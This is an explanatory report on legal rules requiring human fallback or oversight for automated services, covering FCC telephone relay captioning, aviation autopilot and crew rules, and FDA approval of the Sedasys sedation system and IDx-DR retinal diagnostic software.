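# Human fallback rules for automated services in aviation, medicine, finance and telephone relay

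## Automated relay calls and the kinds of human fallback

A human fallback rule is a legal requirement that a person be able to take over from, or replace, an automated service when it fails or when the user asks. Regulators of aviation, medical devices and finance all give people some role in automated work, but that role varies considerably by field. In the United States, the question of human fallback now also arises for the telephone relay services that deaf, hard of hearing and speech-disabled people use to make calls. Before 2020 a person helped relay every such call, but software alone now produces most telephone captions.

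Suppose a woman who is hard of hearing telephones her doctor about a new blood thinner. She speaks for herself, listens as well as she can, and reads captions of the doctor's words on her phone. The doctor tells her she can't take ibuprofen with it. The captioning software misses the end of one word, and her screen reads "You can take ibuprofen with it." The sentence is good English, so nothing about it looks wrong. If something in the doctor's tone makes her doubt it, she can ask the doctor to repeat it, and the software may then get it right.

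If the captions keep failing, a user's next step depends on which company supplies them. Some companies let users choose a human captioner, some decide for themselves whether a human takes part, and some employ no captioners at all. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, described all three arrangements in an order on captioning payments, *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024).

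### Functional equivalence and the TRS Fund

Telecommunications relay services (TRS) let people use the telephone if they are deaf, hard of hearing or deafblind, or have a speech disability. Congress created the national program in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The goal of the relevant provision, now section 225 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, is functional equivalence, which means that relay users should be able to communicate by telephone as well as people without such disabilities.

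Congress gave no test for that phrase. It told the FCC to write minimum standards and settled a few points itself. Relay must run 24 hours a day, at rates no higher than those for an equivalent voice call. Operators may not refuse calls, limit their length, disclose what the parties said, keep a record of it after the call, or intentionally alter it. The FCC must make relay available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", and its rules must not discourage improved technology. Section 225 does not require that a person do the relaying.

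Functional equivalence can support arguments both for and against software. Hearing callers have no stranger on the line, so removing the human operator makes a relay call's privacy closer to that of an ordinary call. Tomer Aharoni, who co-founded the automated provider Nagish (since renamed Rylo), gave this as a motive in an interview, Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026). He said it struck him as absurd that deaf people could not make a private call in 2019. Aharoni has a commercial interest in automated relay, but the confidentiality rules in section 225 suggest that Congress was also concerned about privacy. But a hearing caller hears the doctor's actual voice, while someone who depends on captions has nothing to check them against, so bad captions make the call less like an ordinary one.

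Relay users do not pay for any of this work. The TRS Fund pays relay providers by the minute, and telephone companies, including those that carry calls over the internet, pay into the Fund according to their revenue. The FCC calculated in a June order, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), that the Fund needs $1.56 billion in contributions for the year from July 2026. The contribution for internet-based services is about 2.3 percent of what the contributing companies collect from their customers. Any rule that put more people on relay calls would add to the cost, and telephone subscribers in general would probably pay the increase.

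### How the calls work

The oldest relay service was the model for later ones. A deaf caller typed on a text telephone, a keyboard device that sends characters down a telephone line, and a communications assistant (CA) read the words aloud to the other party and typed back the reply. Few people still call this way. In a November 2025 notice, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025), the FCC estimated interstate use at about 30 million minutes in 2002 and projected about 658,000 for 2025-26. Most of the traffic has moved to internet-based services, of which the FCC recognizes three.

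The woman in the example would use Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS), which the FCC approved in 2007 for people who can speak but have difficulty hearing on the telephone. Most of its users are older people. On a call with a CA, the doctor's voice goes to both her and the CA. The CA repeats each sentence into automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns the CA's speech into text that appears on the woman's screen shortly after the doctor speaks. The National Association of the Deaf's *IP Captioned Telephone Service* calls this repetition "re-voicing". It gives the software one practiced speaker to transcribe instead of whoever is on the line. When the woman replies, the doctor hears her directly, without the CA's help.

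Most human captioning already depends on ASR. Before 2020, the CA usually revoiced the speech for the software. Providers have since developed methods in which the software transcribes the doctor directly and the CA corrects the text. A CA may also type the captions, and at least one company, InnoCaption, has used professional stenographers who work without ASR. Except where stenographers are used, a rule guaranteeing the caller a CA would mostly give her a person working with speech recognition. Her misleading caption could still occur if the CA misheard "can't", if the CA repeated it correctly but the software dropped the ending, or if the CA didn't spot the software's error in time.

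In a fully automated call, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts the doctor's speech to text, which appears on the user's screen. The FCC ruled in 2018 that providers could caption calls this way, and in 2020 it began to certify companies that offer only ASR captioning. ASR-only calls made up about 15 percent of Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS) minutes in mid-2021 and 85 percent by December 2023. By 2024, according to the FCC, no provider used a human communications assistant (CA) on every call.

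Those percentages reflect providers' decisions as well as users' preferences. The FCC found that users increasingly pick software when they have the choice, but also that CA-assisted captioning, in which a person takes an active part, kept a substantially larger share at providers that offered a choice than at providers that chose the mode themselves. Providers had a financial reason to choose software. Until 2024 the Fund paid them $1.30 a minute for either mode, while in 2023 an ASR-only minute cost them about $0.60 and a CA-assisted minute $1.04. The FCC then set separate rates to weaken that incentive. For 2026-27 the rates are $0.95 a minute for ASR-only captions and $1.45 for CA-assisted ones, with a further $0.23 where the CA earns at least $18.38 an hour.

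Internet Protocol Relay (IP Relay) serves people who type because they cannot hear the other party, cannot speak clearly on the telephone, or both. The FCC's archived guide *Internet Protocol IP Relay Service* explains that the user's text goes over the internet to a relay center, where a CA calls the other party by ordinary telephone. The CA reads the user's words aloud and types the answers. In the automated version, an app places the call directly, without a relay center. A synthetic voice speaks what the user types, and ASR turns the reply into text. Because software handles both directions, a failure can affect the doctor as well as the patient. For example, if the synthetic voice garbles the name of a drug, the doctor may answer the wrong question.

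Mistakes in the text also do more harm in IP Relay. The FCC's January 2026 notice, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), observes that most IP CTS users combine the captions with whatever hearing they have, while most IP Relay users have only the text. The woman with the blood thinner might have caught the "t" by ear, which an IP Relay user in her place could not have done. Yet IP Relay has very few human-assisted providers left to fall back on. At the time of the notice, T-Mobile offered the service with CAs, while InnoCaption and Nagish offered it with software under conditional certification, which lets them operate and be paid while the FCC checks their performance in use. The Fund pays all three the same rate, $2.2710 a minute in 2026-27, so a provider that does without CAs keeps whatever it saves.

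Video relay service (VRS) serves people who use American Sign Language, and its CA is a qualified interpreter. The user connects to the interpreter by video from a computer, tablet or phone. The interpreter telephones the other party, voices what the user signs, and signs what the other party says. Nobody types, and the Maryland Department of Disabilities' *Video Relay Service (VRS) and IP Relay* describes the conversation as fairly quick. Interpreters are expensive, and the Fund pays between $4.35 and $8.61 a minute, depending on the size of the provider. VRS still relies on them for every call, though Rylo is working on software to translate between signed and spoken language when no interpreter is available.

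Even here the FCC has considered a use for ASR, which would reverse the usual arrangement by having software check a person's work. Deaf VRS users cannot hear what the interpreter says for them. In its January notice, the FCC asked whether providers should have to caption the interpreter's speech so that users could compare the text with what they had signed.

### Five jobs for a person, and one rule that needs nobody

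When a law requires a human in an automated service, that person may have any of five jobs. All five fall under human oversight, the broad class of rules that give a person some role.

Under constant supervision, a person watches the machine for as long as it runs and corrects it along the way, as when a CA follows one call from beginning to end and repairs the captions. Under the FCC's 2024 order, a provider receives the CA-assisted rate only if the CA attends to that call alone and actively works on the captions. If an employee monitors several calls at once, or watches without correcting, the FCC calls this "general supervision" and the provider receives the lower rate. A law that required only "supervision" would allow either practice, though a patient asking about her medicine would get far more help from a CA who attends to her call alone and corrects the captions.

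A rule may instead let the machine work alone until it fails, then require a person to take over. The takeover depends on someone noticing the failure. If the ASR engine stops, the blank screen makes the failure obvious. In the ibuprofen call, the software produced a fluent sentence, but the doctor could not see it and the patient did not know what the doctor had said, so neither had reason to raise an alarm.

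Takeover at the user's request leaves that judgment to the caller, who does not have to prove that anything has gone wrong. She can ask for a CA when the text turns to nonsense, or before the doctor starts on the test results, because the call matters to her. She is less likely to ask in the case of the missing "t", where she has no reason to suspect an error. The right to ask also has little value unless the provider has a CA free to join. The term "human fallback rule" covers both kinds of takeover, on failure and on request.

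Approval comes earlier, because the machine's output has no effect until a person accepts it. This suits work that can wait a few minutes or days, such as a report that software drafts and a doctor signs, but it works badly in a live conversation. A CA who had to clear every line before it reached the screen might well have stopped the false caption, but would also have slowed each exchange, and delay is a departure from functional equivalence.

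Review afterwards lets a person examine and correct a result once it has taken effect. This can be a real remedy for a refused loan, but it is a weak one for a telephone call, partly because the patient may already have swallowed the tablet. Section 225 also bans keeping the content of a conversation after the call, which protects the user's privacy but leaves a later reviewer without the provider's transcript.

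A quality threshold sets a measured level of performance that a service must reach to start or continue operating, and it doesn't require a person on the call. A regulator could play test recordings through a captioning system, measure the errors, usually as a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken), and let any system that passed run unattended. The regulator could hold CA-assisted captioning to the same threshold, since having a human on the call doesn't guarantee good captions.

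A threshold limits how often errors happen across many calls, including errors that no caller would notice, but it does not help a caller whose own conversation is going badly. A system that gets 98 words in 100 right may still lose the "t" in "can't", and in a plain count of errors, that mistake has the same weight as a dropped "well". A fallback rule can rescue a particular call if somebody sees the need, but it does not improve the software overall. A regulator may adopt either or both.

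The American dispute concerns both kinds of rule. In 2024, a group of accessibility organizations petitioned the FCC to let IP CTS users switch to a CA at any point in a call. In January 2026, the FCC asked whether every IP Relay offering should include a human option or whether a choice among providers protects users enough. The parties also disagree about whether new automated providers should have to wait until the FCC has a numerical standard for judging them.

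## Aviation: pilots who must be able to take over

An autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey while two pilots watch it, ready to take the controls. The pilots hold both constant supervision and takeover on failure, two of the five jobs that a law can give a person. Airworthiness rules govern how manufacturers build the aircraft, and operating rules govern who must be on board and what they do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes both for the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the EU and drafts the EU's rules.

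### The two-pilot minimum

An American airline must put at least two pilots on every flight, one in command and the other second in command. The rule, section 121.385 of the federal aviation regulations (*Composition of flight crew*, Code of Federal Regulations), also bars one person from doing two licensed crew jobs at the same time. For charter and small commuter flights, the corresponding rule (*Composition of flight crew*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) requires a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. On smaller aircraft, section 135.105 lets an approved autopilot replace the second pilot on many flights, so American law already accepts a machine in place of one of the two pilots when few passengers are at risk.

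The European rule similarly requires two pilots for commercial flights on aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets, according to the EASA-commissioned *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

Some Cessna Citation jets are certified for two pilots, but in 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let people fly them alone in private flying. It granted these first to Cessna and later to training companies that could approve individual pilots. The agency reasoned in 1984 that no data specifically showed a loss of safety and that the exemption would produce safety data. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in September, ended the practice. By then, 13 of the 14 exemption holders in one class of training provider had lost their exemptions or failed to get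 them extended because they had broken the conditions or ignored the agency's questions. Some examiners had also falsified records.

The FAA also found that over 18 years these jets, with one pilot aboard, had about twice the accident rate of Citations whose certificates allow a single pilot. This comparison doesn't measure what a second pilot adds, because both groups flew with one pilot. The FAA calculated the rates per aircraft, not per hour flown. The exception may return in another form. In October, Ryan (2026) reported in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that FAA head Bryan Bedford would consider a new route with more training and changes to the aircraft.

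### Disconnecting the autopilot

A pilot can take over only if the autopilot gives up control at once and the pilot knows that it has. Section 25.1329 covers both points for large aircraft. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) gave the section its present form, and the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* contains the text in force on June 10, 2026.

Each pilot must have a button on the control wheel that disconnects the autopilot and another on the thrust levers that disconnects the automatic throttle, both within reach while flying by hand. If a pilot pulls against the autopilot without disconnecting it, its reaction must not create a hazard. In normal conditions, the rule allows disconnection to disturb the aircraft only slightly, well within the crew's ability to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it allows a larger disturbance, even one that injures passengers,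 provided that recovery does not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a light and a sound that differ from every other warning in the cockpit. When the automatic throttle disconnects, they need only a caution, a lower grade of alert. While the system is working, the displays must show which mode it is in. The position of a switch is not enough, because it shows only what a pilot selected, and the aircraft may be doing something else.

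The same rule forbids dangerous loads or deviations from the flight path even when the autopilot malfunctions. Manufacturers may assume that the pilot then "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The rule doesn't specify how long that is, but flight tests in cruise have customarily allowed three seconds after the pilot recognizes the problem.

### How often a system may fail

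Section 25.1309 limits how often aircraft systems may fail, and the limit tightens as the consequences get worse. The FAA revised it in August 2024 by a final rule in the Federal Register (2024) and issued guidance the same week, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), with these figures:

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
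| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. It is also a condition that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one. Meeting the numbers does not guarantee approval, because the FAA regards them as guidelines that support an engineer's judgment.

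Many failures would be catastrophic if the crew did nothing, so manufacturers count on the pilots' response to classify them as less severe. The guidance asks a manufacturer to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilots will respond successfully. An engineer may therefore have to show that a component fails less than once in ten million hours without having to estimate how often pilots would mishandle the failure.

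### Landing in fog

Pilots have the least time to respond when an aircraft lands itself in fog. An airliner's automatic landing system follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent, while a radio altimeter measures height above the ground. At roughly 50 feet, the system reduces thrust and raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare). It also corrects for any crosswind so that the wheels point down the runway. On many aircraft, it keeps steering along the centerline after touchdown.

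A fail-passive system stops working after a failure but does not upset the aircraft. In a common design, two autopilots compare their commands. If the commands differ, there is no way to tell from the comparison which autopilot is faulty, so both disconnect. The aircraft is still in balance and on its path, but a pilot has to finish the landing or climb away.

A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a failure. Some designs have three autopilots, so two that agree can outvote a faulty third. Others have two pairs, and the units in each pair check each other. If the units in one pair disagree, that pair disconnects and the other pair lands the aircraft.

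The difference matters because so little time is left. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet a second. At 100 feet it is roughly eight seconds from the ground, and at 50 feet about four, plus a little more because the flare slows the descent. European rules have allowed fail-operational landings with as little as 75 meters of visibility along the runway, which the aircraft covers in about one second. A pilot who took over at that moment would have to understand the failure, find the runway and flare by hand while seeing almost nothing outside.

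Regulators therefore tie the weather in which an aircraft may land to the redundancy of its equipment. With a fail-passive system, the crew must normally see enough of the runway by a decision height of about 50 feet or climb away, because below that height they may have to land the aircraft themselves. With a fail-operational system, the crew use an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, and may need no decision height. If part of the system fails above the alert height, they break off the approach or change to a less demanding kind of landing. If part fails below it, they let the rest of the system land the aircraft.

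This follows from the table of failures. If a failure happens too close to the ground for anyone to correct it in time, the manufacturer can't count on the pilot to make it less severe. The manufacturer must treat the failure as catastrophic and ensure that no single fault can cause it.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, flew into ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended when speed readings disagree. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

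In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, timed what happened next. One co-pilot announced within about a second that he had the controls, but he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning, which means the wings are about to lose lift, began to sound continuously and went on for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

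The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft would have flown on safely if the crew had held its attitude and thrust. The stall warning may have confused them because the computers cut it off when the measured speed became too low to be credible, so it started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The BEA's conclusions covered both this crew and the safety model, in which manufacturers and regulators had assumed that pilots would initially control the flight path and diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right procedure. In the investigators' account, the two co-pilots had lost their grasp of the situation within about a minute. They were qualified and present, and they had a warning, but they lacked practice in flying an airliner by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

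EASA later ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved. In 2013 the FAA required airlines, by 2019, to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Congress had ordered much of that training after another stall accident, the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, so the requirement was not a response to Air France 447 alone. EASA adopted its own rules on recovery training in 2015.

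### The Boeing 737 MAX

The assumption that pilots could take over affected the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

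Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the assumptions behind the design. The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the movement and counter it within four seconds. A design with one sensor could pass because the ban on single failures applies only to those classed as catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

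The crews in the accidents faced a harder task than the one Boeing had tested. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the nose-down movement. In flight, the same faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Each MCAS activation could last more than nine seconds, and another could follow five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting.

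Lion Air's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, about 11 minutes after takeoff. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about it from the first accident. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, their co-pilot called for the switches that cut off its motor 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast and so far out of balance that the crew could not turn the backup wheel by hand. The flight data indicate that they restored electric power to the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

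Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2020, the FAA required new software before it could fly again in the United States. The new MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time they show a high nose, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month later. The FAA followed one of the Act's instructions in the 2024 guidance, which emphasizes that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew does not recognize or respond to a failure as expected. That makes the assumption easier to challenge, though a manufacturer may still count the response as accomplished once it has done the checks.

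### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while a second pilot sleeps on board. They argue that existing automation, with some additions, could make this arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

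Rutten and colleagues at the Dutch and German aerospace research centers tested that claim for EASA. They first set out, as a baseline, what two pilots do in many situations, from a course change to a fire, and then asked what would change if one were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, and an A350 simulator to study normal flight and equipment failures. In the procedure they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and take a briefing.

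The pilot left on duty was often tired. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. If the lone pilot becomes ill, somebody or something has to notice. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to notice when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as another pilot can. Manufacturers said their aircraft would monitor the pilot but gave no details.

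The sleeping pilot may also be needed before he or she is able to help. Grogginess after waking can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper has 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the emergency and put on an oxygen mask. In less urgent failures, a fixed recovery period would protect against bad decisions, but most pilots in the failure experiments found it hard not to step in before it ended.

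Flying alone also removes the second pilot's check on each decision. In the simulator, one pilot handling a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Other results were more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But in that test the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few pilots took part.

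Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate safety equivalent to that of two pilots. The weakest points were detecting incapacitation, replacing the cross-check and recovering from sleep. The conclusion applies to present cockpits. The researchers could not rule out that a future design would reach that level of safety, because they did not have the details of the manufacturers' planned equipment. A companion study, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, examined flights with one pilot throughout.

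AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA had accepted the need for more research and new technology before airlines could use smaller crews, and had turned its attention to a "smart cockpit". EASA had already moved its decision on them from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Manufacturers therefore still have time to make their case. The additions under discussion include pilot monitoring, help from the ground, automatic emergency descents and regular visits from the cabin crew. Rutten and colleagues thought these visits would help against drowsiness but would be too infrequent to catch every illness in time. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew.

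Pilots' organizations welcomed the findings. The European Cockpit Association called them a "reality check", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The international pilots' federation said they validated its concerns but were "not a final verdict", in IFALPA's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The dispute widened to other aviation workers in December 2026, when the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign. In ITF's announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the American pilots' union president Jason Ambrosi argued that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can replace each other. Unions want to protect jobs as well as safety, and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the EASA study supports Ambrosi's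 argument on cross-checking and incapacitation.

### When the machine replaces the pilot

In some small aircraft, automation is the fallback for the pilot. Emergency autoland takes over when the pilot cannot fly, which matters most when no second pilot is on board. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the system on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, which American and European regulators approved in September 2026, can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land. On another aircraft, the Epic E1000 AX, passengers can start the system from several places in the cabin, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026). The passenger needs no flying skill, but must notice that something is wrong with the pilot. Some versions can also start automatically.

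Garmin first won certification for Autoland in 2020 and now has it on more than 15 aircraft models, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the system's only recorded use in a real emergency was successful. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system engaged.

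One success does not show how often emergency autoland fails. The system also has an easier standard to beat than an airliner's landing system, because the usual alternative is an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. Its approval is therefore poor evidence that a machine could replace a healthy pilot on an ordinary flight.

### Trained people, already present, with time to act

The rules for airliners assume that the people who take over have trained for the task, are already in the cockpit and have time to act. Regulators protect each of these conditions. American airline captains must complete a check or simulator training about every six months. European guidance lets a pilot on a two-person crew nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the pilot must then wait another 20 minutes before taking control. The FAA says a warning of a potentially catastrophic failure should come while the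 aircraft and its crew can still prevent the catastrophe. If the crew can't perform a task that the safety analysis relies on, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

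## Medical devices: proof required before a machine works alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell and on what conditions. If a device's failure could hurt a patient, the agency can require a clinician to stand by, much as aviation regulators require pilots. It can also let the device work unattended once the manufacturer has proved in a trial that it performs well enough. Each approval covers a stated use and patient group, so the FDA may let a machine work alone on one task but require a clinician for another. The decision depends largely on how quickly a failure would cause harm and whether a trial can measure how often failures happen.

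### Sedasys: an anesthesia professional on site

Sedasys was a machine made by Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, to sedate patients while a doctor passed a camera into the bowel (colonoscopy) or the stomach (upper endoscopy). It gave propofol, a drug that wears off quickly but can take a patient from drowsiness into general anesthesia, when breathing may stop. The drug's label therefore allows only people trained in general anesthesia to give it. Sedasys would let a nurse without that training give propofol under a gastroenterologist's direction.

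The machine measured the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by making a sound or vibration and timing how long the patient took to squeeze a handset. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine responded to abnormal readings. If blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, it sounded a warning, paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell much further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure might have nothing to do with sedation, so the machine sounded an alarm without stopping the drug and left the clinician to decide what to do.

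Ethicon tested Sedasys in 2007 on 1,000 patients at eight sites. The trial randomly assigned each patient to Sedasys or to the usual sedatives, midazolam and an opioid, given by a nurse. The main endpoint, which the company chose in advance, was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent. In colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual sedatives. In upper endoscopy, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

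Some of the advantage may have come from the oxygen supply. Sedasys automatically gave more oxygen when a patient's level fell, while the trial required only a minimum flow for the comparison group. In colonoscopy, about the same share of patients had pauses in breathing of more than 30 seconds with Sedasys (35 percent) as without it (33 percent).

Sedasys, a computer-assisted propofol sedation system, met its endpoint for colonoscopy, but 12 of 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, against 5 of 504 in the comparison group. An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 for approval with conditions. The FDA still rejected the system in 2010, and the company appealed, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* by AORN, the association of operating-room nurses.

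The FDA finally approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for fairly healthy adults and only with two people at hand. One had to be a member of the doctor's team, trained in propofol's effects on breathing and circulation, whose only task during the procedure was to manage the sedation. The other, an anesthesia professional, had to be "immediately available", which the agency defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency.

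The FDA specified how Ethicon could get the second condition lifted. One study of 866 patients would check that staff responded to every serious oxygen alarm, and a single confirmed failure could keep the condition in place. Another study, of 7,430 patients, would count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. The goal was to show with 99 percent confidence that this happened to no more than 1 patient in 1,000. Two rescues, or one caused by a flaw in the training program, would count as failure. This study would have given regulators a direct measure of how often the standby person was needed, which they seldom get.

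The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both of Ethicon's studies as terminated. The company withdrew the machine in March 2016, less than a year into a rollout at four sites, and denied that safety was a reason. However, it had begun a recall in May 2015 that the FDA put in its most serious class, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a record kept by the investigative journalists at ICIJ.

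Clinics had little financial reason to use Sedasys. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* put its cost at $150 to $200 a case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesia provider, but the saving went to insurers, who usually paid the anesthesia provider separately. Clinics had to cover the cost of Sedasys from their fixed payment for the procedure. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reported that the American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members stood to lose work, had also campaigned against the machine.

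The standby condition probably hurt sales as well. Only clinics with an anesthesia professional on site could use Sedasys, and they had less reason to buy it. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the anesthesiologists' society, told AORN it was unclear whether that professional had to be in the room or could be a few minutes away. One of the four sites, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and patient satisfaction. Those results are encouraging but don't answer the question the two studies were meant to settle.

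### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR is software that looks for the disease in photographs taken at a primary care clinic. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorized to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. A missed case of retinopathy usually causes harm over months or years, which leaves time for a later test to find it, whereas an overdose of the sedative propofol can kill within minutes.

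The company, IDx, discussed the performance endpoints with the FDA before the trial. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because the trial only had to show that the true figures were above 75 and 77.5 percent.

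The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care practices. Partway through, recruitment focused on people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded those images by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Because IDx funded the trial, an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

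Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent, both above the targets. The uncertainty range for sensitivity was 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the trial ruled out 75 percent but could not rule out a true figure slightly below 85. Another 40 people lacked complete expert grading. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent and specificity 89.8 percent.

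Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading standard, all below the 75 percent minimum for a machine working alone. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different patients, but it suggests that a rule requiring an eye doctor would not necessarily have found more disease, even if every patient had kept the appointment.

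### Patients whose photographs the software cannot read

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph before it looks for disease. In the trial, the operator could make three attempts, then give drops to widen the pupils and make three more. If the pictures were still too poor, the software gave no diagnosis. Under the FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the clinic should then retest the patient at once or refer them to an eye care provider. According to its warnings, someone whose photographs fail even after the drops may have disease that threatens their sight.

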